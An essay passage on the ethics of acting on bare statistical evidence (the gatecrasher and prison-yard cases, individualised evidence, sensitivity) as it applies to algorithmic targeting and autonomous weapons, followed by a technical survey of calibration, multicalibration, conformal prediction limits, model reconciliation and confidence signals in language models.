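The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published the best-known case in 1977, and *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (Schauer, 2021) quotes it in full. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid and the rest climbed the fence. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say who paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that this spectator didn't pay is 0.501, and a civil court requires only a probability above 0.5. But Cohen thought it "manifestly unjust" for the spectator to lose. *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence* (2015) quotes his point that the organisers could win the same case against everyone and collect 1,000 admissions, although 499 people had already paid.

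The prison yard example, which later writers adapted from one by the law professor Charles Nesson, rules out the explanation that people hesitate only because 0.501 is so close to even. A hundred prisoners are exercising when 99 of them attack a guard, following a plan that the other prisoner knew nothing about. No evidence shows which prisoner did not take part. The state prosecutes one of the hundred at random, and the probability that this prisoner is guilty is 99 percent.

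A court using Blackstone's threshold of 90.9 percent would convict, as would one that capped wrongful convictions at one in a hundred. Most people who consider the case would not. Ross notes that psychologists have confirmed this reluctance in experiments and call it the Wells effect. Nesson (1979), in *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences*, argues that the criminal standard of proof rules out an "unassisted leap from aggregate likelihood to a conclusion of guilt". Courts are not entirely consistent about this. In 1980 a Michigan appeals court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90 percent of such trucks.

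A court that convicted all 100 prisoners would be certain to convict an innocent one. But a court that convicts in 100 unrelated trials, each with independent evidence that makes guilt 99 percent probable, should also expect one wrongful conviction, and has only a 37 percent chance of making none. An objection to the prisoner's conviction based on the number of innocent people convicted would therefore apply almost equally to ordinary trials.

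Schauer thinks 99 percent is the wrong figure, because a prosecutor has to charge a particular act, such as stabbing the guard in the chest. If there was one such wound, the probability that a randomly chosen prisoner inflicted it is 1 percent. Similarly, the probability that a given spectator made one particular fraudulent entry is 0.1 percent. Schauer compares these cases to that of a man who admits to one of ten recent burglaries but won't say which. A court couldn't convict him of any of them.

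This may explain what courts do, but it is less helpful for an army that targets people for belonging to an armed group, because membership isn't a single act. Schauer also isn't sure that the law is right to insist on a particular act. If four women independently accuse a man of sexual assault, and each accusation is 80 percent likely to be true, a court that requires a probability above 90 percent will acquit him of all four, even though the probability that he committed at least one is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.84 percent.

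### A causal link between the evidence and the fact

*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) describes a case in which the act is specific. Tice and Simonson independently fire shotguns at Summers, Tice firing 95 pellets and Simonson 5. One pellet kills Summers, and nobody can tell whose it was. The probability that Tice killed him is 95 percent, but Thomson is uncomfortable with convicting Tice of murder on that basis.

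Thomson suggests that what is missing is individualised evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the defendant's guilt. There are three ways to have one, which Thomson illustrates with a car accident caused by a taxi from one of two companies, Red Cab or Green Cab:

- The fact causes the evidence. A witness says the taxi looked red because it was red.
- The evidence helps to cause the fact. Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening, which turned into a drunken brawl.
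- Both have the same cause. A drunk driver crashes a red taxi into a parked car four blocks further on, shortly afterwards.

Red Cab's share of the taxis in town has no such connection to the accident. If a jury relied on it and reached a true verdict, that would be "just luck". Thomson is sympathetic to the view that punishing someone on that basis is unjust even if they are guilty.

The prison yard is a harder test than it looks, because a guilty prisoner did have some effect on the evidence: by joining the attack, he helped make the count 99 instead of 98. Thomson's discussion of the taxis suggests the reply that something distinguishing the defendant from the others has to play the causal role. Footage of the defendant's face could meet this requirement, but the count does not, because it would be the same whichever 99 prisoners attacked.

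A machine score could pass this test, because Thomson doesn't object to numbers as such. Suppose the racial composition of an employer's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate could explain both this difference and the rejection of one applicant, so the statistics are individualised evidence. Similarly, a man's membership of an armed group may lead him to phone its commanders, and those calls may raise his score. But if calls by his brother or the previous owner of his phone raised the score, his own conduct did not produce it. The operator therefore has to know what raised the score in this case.

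### Whether the evidence would have been different

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, offer a different explanation. They call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets doesn't know from the odds alone that it has lost, because they would believe the same if it had won. Someone who checks the numbers in a newspaper does know, even if the chance of a misprint makes the probability of error one in a million, because the newspaper would most probably have printed the ticket's number if it had won.

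Convicting the random prisoner fails this test. If he had refused to join in, the court would still have known that 98 or 99 of the 100 were guilty, and would still have convicted him. A video that shows his face as he attacks passes the test, because it most probably wouldn't show him attacking if he hadn't.

Whether a machine score is sensitive depends on what score the same man would have had if he weren't a militant. The false positive rate can be a misleading guide to this. Suppose that a system flags 10 percent of all non-members but 70 percent of non-members whose brothers are militants. If a man with a militant brother had never joined, he would still have the brother, and the system would probably still have flagged him. The flag is therefore not sensitive for him, even though the system flags only 10 percent of non-members overall.

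Sensitive evidence can also be weak. The hypothetical system described at the start flags only one non-member in ten, but about 85 percent of the people it flags are non-members. When it flags a member whose circumstances are otherwise ordinary, the flag is sensitive, because the system would most probably not have flagged him if he were not a member. But an operator who knows only that the system flagged someone should think that person is probably innocent. An institution that requires sensitive evidence therefore also needs a threshold for the probability of guilt.

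### Knowing that this person is not the exception

The philosopher Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that legal proof requires knowledge. A criminal jury has to know that the defendant is guilty, while in a civil case it is enough to know that the defendant is more likely than not to be liable. To know something, a person has to be able to rule out the relevant ways it could be false. In the prison yard example, one of these is that the defendant is the prisoner who refused to join, and nothing the jury has heard rules that out.

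A high score has the same weakness if the operator knows nothing else, because this man could still be one of the system's mistakes. Raising the score from 90 to 99.9 percent makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. The operator could make more progress by investigating how the system goes wrong, for example by finding out who was using the phone and whether the man works for the civil defence.

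Nobody can rule out every possibility of error, since witnesses lie and people fake videos. Thomson's account suggests that how much one should check depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If someone asks whether there is cold chicken in the icebox, it is normally enough to remember putting some there that morning. If a wrong answer would cause the person asking a terrible loss, one should get up and look. For a killing, this would mean investigating even fairly remote possibilities of error.

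Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, raise a practical problem for the causal and sensitivity accounts. If a defendant is innocent, his guilt can't have caused the evidence, and the evidence didn't change with the facts. A judge therefore can't know whether the evidence was individualised without knowing whether the defendant was guilty. Moss's account has the same problem, because nobody can know something false. Thomson could answer that a judge can be more or less confident that the causal link exists, as with any other fact.

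Schmidt and colleagues prefer an account by the philosopher Martin Smith, under which evidence is good enough if a mistake would call for an explanation. If a video shows a prisoner attacking the guard and he turns out to be innocent, something must have gone wrong, such as tampering. If a randomly chosen prisoner turns out to be the innocent one, there is nothing to explain. Schmidt and colleagues argue that DNA-matching software can meet this standard, but they see problems for COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending that a US court used when it sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. By the officers' account of Lavender, the army accepted errors without looking for an explanation of each one.

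Even a score built entirely from someone's own conduct might not be acceptable. Jorgensen argues in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that people must be able to anticipate which facts about them the authorities will use as predictors, and to avoid those facts by choice. A man can't do this if he doesn't know that frequently changing phones raises his score.

### Witnesses make mistakes too

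Critics of these accounts reply that all evidence is statistical in the end. Enoch and colleagues compare two lawsuits against the Blue Bus Company. In one, a witness who is right 70 percent of the time says the bus was blue. In the other, the only evidence is that the company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. Courts readily accept the witness's testimony and usually reject the market-share evidence, although the probability of a mistake is the same.

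Thomson accepts that confidence in a witness may rest on statistics about how often such witnesses are right. Those statistics, unlike the market share, support the claim that the colour of the bus caused the testimony. This shows that the distinction between the two kinds of evidence is coherent, but not that it is worth any additional wrongful convictions.

Enoch and colleagues don't think it is. They imagine choosing a legal system for one's children to live under. System A convicts only on evidence of the right philosophical kind, while System B ignores such distinctions but convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose B, and consider choosing A a kind of fetishism. They return to this warning in a later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*

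Their own reason for distrusting statistics in court is about incentives. Suppose 98 percent of the people at a stadium are gatecrashers, and courts convict on that figure. John will face conviction whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to pay. Much the same would apply to a young man in a war zone who expects the army to target him because of his relatives and neighbourhood, since staying out of the armed group wouldn't make him much safer.

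The incentive argument doesn't extend to every irreversible action. When doctors consider withdrawing life support, they estimate the patient's chances from the outcomes of similar patients, and the patient can't change those statistics. Enoch and colleagues say the law has no reason to treat statistical evidence as worse than other kinds where the incentives are absent. The fourth position is therefore much stronger for executions and targeted killings, which are based on what someone has supposedly done or joined, than for medical decisions.

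Jorgensen, in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical and Individualized Evidence*, suggests a less absolute version of this position. Relying on statistics exposes everyone in the group to a new kind of risk, which raises the stakes of a mistake. Evidence that traces back to a person's voluntary behaviour can lower those stakes. A decision theorist could accept this by making H larger when the evidence is statistical, which would raise the threshold, though a high enough probability could still meet it.

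### What refusing to act can cost

Refusing to act on an error rate can also lead to deaths. If the 99 guilty prisoners go free and each has a 5 percent chance of killing someone later, about five people would die on average, whereas executing all 100 prisoners would kill one innocent person. This is a serious argument against releasing the prisoners but a weaker one for executing them, because imprisonment would prevent most of the same deaths. The argument for killing is stronger on a battlefield where the army can't capture anyone.

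On Thomson's account, the more the loss from a mistake exceeds the loss from failing to act, the surer a jury must be that it has individualised evidence. A large enough loss from inaction could therefore excuse weak evidence about the person, but it would not make a group statistic sufficient. Someone who holds this view strictly has to accept that some people will die because the institution waited for individualised evidence. They could defend this by saying that an institution is more responsible for the people it kills than for those it fails to protect.

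### Further evidence, delay or prohibition

People who reject action on a rate alone draw different practical conclusions. The mildest is that the institution must find further evidence about the individual. According to *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence*, the legal scholar Glanville Williams proposed a rule for the gatecrasher case that the evidence must point to a single defendant. Under the decision theorists' rule, even a perfect check isn't worth doing once the probability is high enough, but someone who requires individualised evidence would still insist on it.

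A suspect's failure to give an explanation when asked is a poor substitute for such evidence. Nesson discusses the trial of a man found at an illegal still, in which the judge told jurors they could infer that he was operating it unless he explained his presence to their satisfaction. Nesson objects that this turns the defendant's silence into evidence before the prosecution has proved its case. Silence is even weaker evidence when the suspect doesn't know that anyone suspects him, as with most people on a target list.

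Others conclude that the institution should delay. The basic objection to acting on a rate doesn't depend on irreversibility, since Cohen's organisers were suing only for the price of admission, which a court could later order them to repay. But irreversibility matters most to the argument for delay, because an execution removes any chance to use evidence found later. A state that had already convicted someone on other grounds could keep them in prison while it looked for more evidence. In the prison yard case, such evidence may never turn up, so a court that keeps waiting for it has in effect decided to acquit.

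The strictest conclusion is prohibition. Sabera argues in *Beyond “Fairness”* that predictive tools such as COMPAS infringe the right to be treated as an individual, so making them fairer or more accurate doesn't justify their use in punishment. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used to apply force against people, along with any whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow others under restrictions, such as limits on their targets and on where and how long they operate.

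The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. After someone activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, so the user doesn't choose the particular person it kills. The ICRC fears that such weapons will hit civilians and that soldiers will struggle to comply with the laws of war, which have their own rules for cases of doubt. It also objects on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software. The ban wouldn't cover Lavender as the officers described it, because a person approved each target, however briefly.

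The accounts of individualised evidence support only part of this ban. A profile such as "adult male in this district" doesn't qualify as individualised evidence under any of them, for the same reasons that the count in the prison yard doesn't. But a sensor that locates the person firing a rifle gives evidence that the shooting caused, and that would most probably be absent if the person hadn't fired. To justify prohibiting a weapon that attacks only on such evidence, the ICRC needs either its ethical claim that a human being should make the decision to kill, or an argument that no weapon could reliably limit its attacks in this way in battle.

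The United States argued the other side in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*. It said that automation could make commanders more aware of civilians, improve estimates of a strike's effects, and let munitions deactivate themselves if they miss. It added that automated selection and engagement of targets could make strikes more accurate, and that robots could reduce the need for soldiers to shoot immediately in self-defence. Israel has also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

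Several of these benefits would still be possible under the ICRC's ban, because a munition can deactivate itself, or a computer can warn of nearby civilians, while a person still chooses whom to attack. The disagreement is over a weapon that selects people by itself and kills fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same circumstances. Enoch and colleagues' reasoning implies that someone choosing which army their children should live near would pick the one with the more accurate weapons. A government relying on that argument would have to show that the weapon was more accurate in the conditions where it would be used. Even then, the ICRC's ethical objection would remain, because it doesn't depend on how many mistakes the weapon makes.

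## Can a probability be right for a single case?

Applying a cost threshold requires a probability for the case, and capping errors requires a system that at least ranks the cases correctly. Calibration is the usual evidence that a system's probabilities are right, but it only describes how a set of predictions turned out. In *On Individual Risk*, a survey of what probabilities for single cases could mean, the statistician Dawid (2014) imagines a place where it rains on half of all days. One weather forecaster announces 50 percent every evening. Another has a crystal ball, announces either 0 or 100 percent, and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated. If it rains every second day, anyone can expose the first forecaster by checking only the days when rain is due, because the forecast is still 50 percent but it rains every time.

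The first forecaster is like the earlier system that gave every resident of Gaza the base rate of 2 percent. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) explains that calibration lets someone work out how many of the predicted events will happen, but not which ones.

### One person in several groups

The obvious way to estimate a probability for one person is to count how often the outcome occurs among similar people, but everyone belongs to many groups, and the groups have different rates. The logician John Venn pointed this out in the nineteenth century, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of an insurer who gets one risk for a client from data on people born in the same year and another from data on men. Treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't avoid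 the difficulty, because a similar problem arises in choosing which beliefs to start from, a point that Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) credit to the philosopher Alan Hájek in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*.

Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl fails 10 percent of his exams and 40 percent of students fail statistics. Both figures are correct, and each is a reasonable estimate of Karl's risk of failing for someone who knows nothing else. Someone who knows both should combine them, but Dawid notes that it is far from obvious how.

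Looking only at people who belong to both groups may leave too few records for a precise estimate. Suppose an intelligence service has records of 1,000 men who often changed phones, of whom 950 were militants, and of 500 men with a militant brother, of whom 350 were militants. A new suspect fits both descriptions. If only 20 men in the records also fit both, the two rates of 95 and 70 percent put no limit on the rate for men like him, because all or none of the 20 could have been militants. If 14 were, the estimate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 48 to 85 percent. Adding a third fact about the suspect might leave nobody in the records to compare him with.

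The choice of group has already affected irreversible decisions. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that she had both breasts removed after doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. Dawid traces the figure to a genetics company's website, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Jolie had a mutation in one of them, so the figure was the top of a range for a broader group than hers. She may still have made a good decision.

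Computer scientists have tried to automate the choice of group. *Personalized Prediction By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (2025) describes the task as finding a group that contains the person and in which nearly everyone has the outcome. It cites a proof by Juba and Li that no efficient method can do this for groups defined by joining conditions with "and", such as "changed phones and has a militant brother". A successful search would also be dangerous for a suspect, because it would look for a group that includes him and in which almost everyone is guilty.

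### Is there a true risk to find?

Some people have concluded that group rates are irrelevant to individuals. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that a delinquent doesn't have an 80 percent chance of reoffending just because 80 percent of similar delinquents do. He will either reoffend or not, and someone who knew all the causes could predict which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied that if every patient were unique, doctors could learn nothing from earlier patients. Hill's reply is convincing, but it leaves open which earlier patients doctors should learn from.

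Dawid thinks that objective individual risks don't exist. A person's "deep" risk, as he calls it, would be the value the rate settles on as the description of the person becomes more detailed. He sees little reason to believe in such a value. Evidence for it would be hard to collect, since fewer people match as the description gets more detailed, until only the person is left. Even the probability that a tossed coin lands heads might become 0 or 1 with enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air.

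Dawid then tries the opposite approach, which starts from individual forecasts and tests them on sets of cases. The tests become progressively stricter:

1. Over all days, the average forecast must match the share of days with rain.
2. The same must hold on all days with the same forecast, such as 30 percent.
3. It must hold on sets chosen without looking at the weather, such as every second day.
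4. It must hold on any set that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days.

If two forecasters have the same information and both pass every test of the fourth kind, the difference between their forecasts must shrink toward zero. The information therefore nearly determines the forecasts, but only in the long run. Either forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of days and still pass, so the tests never determine the forecast for any particular day.

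The result also depends on what the forecasters know. The psychologist Paul Meehl described a Professor Glotz who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays. Someone who learns that Glotz has just broken a leg should lower the probability to nearly zero, but 90 percent was still correct for someone who didn't know about the injury. The probability for a single case therefore has to be based on what the institution knows, which is why a fact it could easily have found out matters so much.

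Uncertainty about an outcome is different from uncertainty about its probability. A 2007 paper on violence risk by Hart, Michie and Cooke describes a card game that a player wins 75 percent of the time. Because the contents of the deck are known, the probability of winning a single deal is exactly 75 percent, and only the result is uncertain. Dawid criticises the paper, which calculated a margin of error from 12 to 99 percent for that probability. Real suspects have no equivalent of a deck with known contents. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) defines a group's risk as the average of its members' risks, and points out that the members' outcomes can't fully determine what those individual risks were.

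### Calibration within many groups

Dawid's stricter tests suggest a practical improvement, which is to require calibration in many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call this multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They worried about lenders who assign everyone in a poor community its average chance of repaying a loan. These predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole, but they harm the members who would almost certainly repay.

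Developers choose a collection of groups and a tolerance, α. The predictions are multicalibrated if, for every group S in the collection and every predicted probability v,

|v − share who have the condition among members of S with prediction v| ≤ α

apart from a small allowance for sets with very few people. The groups can overlap, and nobody has to list them by hand. The developers specify a kind of test instead, such as any combination of four recorded facts, and the collection contains every sufficiently large group that such a test can pick out. They then search for a group and a prediction that break the rule, shift the predictions for those people towards the observed share, and repeat until they find no more violations.

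Suppose a system gives 1,000 men a 90 percent probability of being militants, and 900 of them are. Of the 100 who have a militant brother, only 60 are militants, while 840 of the other 900 are. Correcting for this lowers the probability to 60 percent for the 100 and raises it to 93 percent for the rest. At Blackstone's threshold of 90.9 percent, the institution would have acted on none of the 1,000 before the correction, but now acts on 900. The 100 men with militant brothers are safer than before if the threshold is later lowered.

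Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that developers can correct any existing system in this way without making it less accurate, measured by squared error. But the correction protects only groups that are large enough and that the chosen tests can identify. If the data don't record whether a phone had a previous owner, no test can pick out people with second-hand phones, and errors about them can stay hidden inside larger groups. Two multicalibrated systems can also give the same person very different probabilities.

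### Why no method can guarantee every case

Conformal prediction has a similar weakness. It produces sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen average rate, but the rate can be much lower for some groups. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose predictions hold for 95 percent of patients overall but for none under 25. Every patient would want the 95 percent rate to hold for people exactly like them.

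Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved, building on work by Lei and Wasserman, that no method can promise this for every possible population and still be useful. The argument goes roughly as follows for a 95 percent guarantee:

1. Take a suspect whose exact description is so rare that the sample almost certainly contains nobody like him.
2. Imagine a second population that is identical, except that everyone with a description very close to his is a civilian. A sample from it would almost certainly look the same.
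3. The guarantee has to hold in the second population too, so the set for this suspect must include "civilian" at least 95 percent of the time.
4. The same method applied to the same sample gives the same set, so this is also true in the real population.
5. Repeating the argument with "militant" in place of "civilian" shows that the set must include that answer at least 95 percent of the time as well.

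The set therefore contains both answers at least 90 percent of the time, which amounts to abstaining on nearly everyone.

A weaker guarantee doesn't help much. An institution that wants 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population can get it by requiring 99.5 percent coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell on one such group, they would be at most 5 percent of its cases. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this crude solution, which usually makes the prediction sets very large.

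The later paper *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) examines intervals for the probability itself. This is closer to what the first position needs, since the institution wants to know whether someone's probability is above the threshold. The result is again discouraging. If everyone's true probability is 90 percent, any 95 percent interval that is valid without assumptions must be at least 75 percentage points wide on average. If everyone's true probability is 50 percent, even a 90 percent interval must be at least 90 points wide on average. More data doesn't reduce these minimum widths.

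Developers can respond to this problem in two ways. They can make assumptions, for example that people with similar descriptions have similar probabilities. This is often reasonable, but the guarantee then depends on the assumption, which is wrong for a man who has just bought a militant's old phone. Or they can settle for a weaker guarantee that covers categories of people rather than individuals. The proofs apply when no exact description ever recurs. If a system instead sorts people into nine categories, each with hundreds of known cases, the institution can measure the error rate in each category.

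The limit depends on how varied the groups are when they fall between nine categories and every possible group. Barber and colleagues measure this variety with the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the groups can divide up in every possible way. Useful guarantees are possible when the VC dimension is much smaller than the sample size, but not when it is more than about twice the sample size. More recent work also aims for less than full case-level coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a version that requires correct average coverage under chosen weightings of the population, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions one that gets closer to individual cases by assuming a particular form for the scores.

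### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can have the same overall accuracy and still give the same person very different probabilities, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If an institution has one model that puts a suspect at 95 percent and another that puts him at 75 percent, the choice of model could decide whether he lives.

Roth and colleagues show that two such models can't both be as good as the data allow. Their procedure, Reconcile, uses the disagreement to improve them. The developers first choose a gap that matters, ε, and a share of people on whom they will tolerate gaps larger than that, α. They also need a set of known cases that neither model saw in training. Then:

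1. They find everyone for whom the two predictions differ by more than ε. If these people are less than a share α of the total, they stop.
2. They separate the people for whom the first model's prediction is higher from those for whom the second model's is higher.
3. In each group, they compare each model's average prediction with the share who really have the condition.
4. They find the largest mismatch, after allowing for the size of the group, and shift that model's predictions for that group by the amount of the mismatch.
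5. They go back to the first step.

Suppose there are 10,000 people and ε is 10 percentage points. Model A predicts 95 percent for a first group of 2,000 people and 75 percent for a second group of 2,000, while model B does the reverse. Their predictions are the same for everyone else. In both groups, 80 percent of people have the condition, so the models are equally accurate, but each is 15 points too high for one group. The first correction lowers A's prediction for the first group from 95 to 80 percent, and the second correction lowers B's prediction for the second group by the same amount. The models' predictions for each group now differ by only 5 points, and each model's average squared error has fallen by 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0045. At Blackstone's threshold, each model would have recommended acting on 2,000 of these 4,000 people before the corrections, and neither recommends acting on any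 of them now.

The procedure must end, because each correction reduces a model's squared error by at least αε²/16, and the error can't fall below zero. The amount of data certain to be enough grows in proportion to 1/(α³ε²), apart from smaller factors. Halving α, the tolerated share of disagreements, can therefore take eight times as many known cases. The amount doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how detailed the descriptions of people are.

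Multiplicity still occurs in practice because developers usually restrict themselves to one type of model, such as small decision trees, and a corrected model may no longer be of that type. Roth and colleagues also stress that they guarantee that models will agree, not that they will be right. Rain might have a probability of 50 percent every day, or God might have chosen in advance which half of the days would be wet, and no record of past weather could distinguish the two. If two models both predicted 50 percent every day, they would have no disagreement to reconcile, even if the wet days had already been chosen.

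The models will still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine one called Kasey, who isn't helped by the models' agreement about 99 percent of other people. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using the prediction that is more favourable to Kasey, which is feasible for an institution because there are few such people. Even a small difference can matter. If one model gives 90 percent and the other 92, they agree for most purposes, but their predictions fall on opposite sides of Blackstone's threshold. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that makes the models agree on the best action as well as the probability.

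### Deciding with a range

A small sample, several reference classes or models that still disagree may therefore leave an institution with a range of probabilities for one person. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) shows how this can change a decision. In its example, Jev, an AI model that returns probabilities instead of text, helps to decide whether to approve a transaction automatically. A wrong action costs 100, a correct one costs nothing, and deferring to a slower procedure costs 45.

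| | Jev's original probability, 0.632 | Corrected probability, 0.400 | Worst case in the range 0.400 to 0.767 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as if true | 36.8 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Act as if false | 63.2 | 40.0 | 76.7 |
| Defer | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

The first two columns show expected losses. For the range, the table shows each action's expected loss at the probability that is worst for that action. Acting as if the claim is true is worst at 0.400, where the expected loss is 100 × (1 − 0.400) = 60, and acting as if it is false is worst at 0.767. A different action has the lowest figure in each column, so whether the institution should act as if the claim is true, act as if it is false, or defer depends on how it describes the same output.

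The range is open to question, since Porcedda derived it from a formula fitted to artificial questions, assuming that Jev leaves out a third answer, "uncertain". The choice of rule matters just as much. Someone who used the midpoint of the range, about 0.58, would expect a loss of about 42 from acting as if the claim is true, and would therefore act rather than defer. The worst-case rule is more cautious because it ignores how plausible the low end is. An opponent of a strike could nearly always find one more reference class with a lower rate and so prevent the strike. But if the loss from deferring were more than 60, for example because an attack was imminent, the worst-case rule would also recommend acting as if the claim is true.

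### When the population changes

All these methods use past cases, but people on both sides of a war change their behaviour. As in the earlier example, a score of 90 percent can come to mean 44 percent when a system calibrated on one population is used on another. Multicalibration is more reliable if only the mix of groups changes. Suppose one group has an error rate of 2 percent and another 18 percent. If the second group grows from half of the cases to four fifths, the average error rate rises from 10 to 14.8 percent, but the figure for each group is still correct. If militants swap phones with civilians, however, the rates within the groups change, and the old calibration is no longer valid.

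The other guarantees fail for related reasons. Either kind of change breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction needs, so its coverage can fall. Reconciled models agree on 99 percent of people like those in the sample, but Roth and colleagues warn that the models may disagree on many people if the sample doesn't match the population.

Monitoring can detect some of this. Without knowing any correct answers, an institution can notice that the system is flagging more people than before, or that their ages or districts have changed. But to notice that the same score now means something different, it has to compare predictions with outcomes. It needs to check roughly 250 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10 to 15 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the rise affects only a group that makes up 2 percent of cases, a random sample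 would need about 12,500 cases to include 250 from that group. Sampling the group directly would be better, but the institution can only do that if it already suspects which group has changed.

### A number for a finely described group

An institution can still justify a probability if it presents the number as the rate among everyone who fits a certain description. Dawid gives the example of Cain, a prisoner whom a parole board might release. An assessor should use everything they know about Cain and about others to state a probability that he will be violent. Nobody can check that number by itself. But if the assessor's forecasts about many prisoners have matched what happened, in as many kinds of case as anyone could test, others have some reason to trust the forecast about Cain.

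Such a number is enough to choose a policy. Höltgen proves that if predictions are calibrated among cases with the same stakes, the total benefit an institution expects equals the total it will get. An army that acts against 1,000 people, each with a well-tested 95 percent probability of being the right target, can therefore know beforehand that about 50 will be the wrong people. This supports the first position's calculation of harms, but it doesn't provide the individualised evidence that the fourth position requires.

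The description of a case should be as detailed as the data allow, but more detail leaves fewer cases for testing the probability. Dawid thinks that courts might reasonably accept a less detailed description to get a better-tested probability, and that a law could specify which characteristics to use. A prisoner could then appeal on the grounds that the assessment had left out something relevant. A man on a target list can't appeal, so the institution has to check for relevant omissions itself before it acts.

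## Do language models know which of their answers are wrong?

All of these methods start from a system that scores each case. Institutions increasingly get recommendations from language models and from agents, which are language models that can also use software tools, and these give their answers in words. To find out how likely a particular answer is to be right, an institution needs some other measure of the model's confidence and has to check that measure against cases with known answers.

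### Where a confidence signal comes from

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it calculates a score for every possible token, and if a question has a fixed set of answers, these scores can serve as a measure of confidence. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, label the possible answers with letters and read off the scores of those letters, without letting the model write anything. If z_i is the score of letter i, the probability of that answer is

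p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

where the sum covers the letters on offer and T is the correction from temperature scaling. If two answers have scores of 3 and 1 and T is 1, the first has a probability of 88 percent. The probabilities always add up to 100 percent, even if the right answer isn't on the list.

Yan and Guo's most accurate model chose the right option in about 87 percent of 307,900 test decisions. A single value of T reduced the calibration error over the whole test but increased it in some subject areas. Routine steps in preparing a model for use, such as storing its numbers less precisely, changed between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of its decisions without changing its accuracy. On a list of 37,000 people, that would be roughly 150 to 400 different recommendations, and nobody could detect them from the average error rate.

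Another method is to ask the model how confident it is. An institution can do this even when it can't see the token scores, but the stated number may mean very little. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a small model that runs on users' own devices. Its stated confidence in factual answers averaged 98.8 percent, and 68 percent of all its answers were both confident and wrong. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect measure scores 1. This model's stated confidence scored 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance.

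A model's stated confidence is better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones when it is asked for after the model has worked out its answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.50 when researchers asked beforehand and 0.79 when they asked afterwards. Models also tend to be overconfident in their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave some wrong answers a confidence close to zero when the answers appeared to come from the user, but up to 60 percent when they appeared as the model's own. An institution might therefore get a more useful confidence estimate by presenting the recommendation to the model as someone else's.

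The institution can also put the same question to the model several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, and only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. In a later paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple version of this check on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and if they weren't, it gave no answer. The reported scores imply these results for two of the models:

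| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single answer | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-5, two answers must agree | 42% | 14% | 44% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, single answer | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, two answers must agree | 61% | 9% | 30% | 13% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and about one seventh of the right ones. When GPT-5's two answers agreed, they were still wrong a quarter of the time. Repeating the question won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, such as one caused by a false entry in a file.

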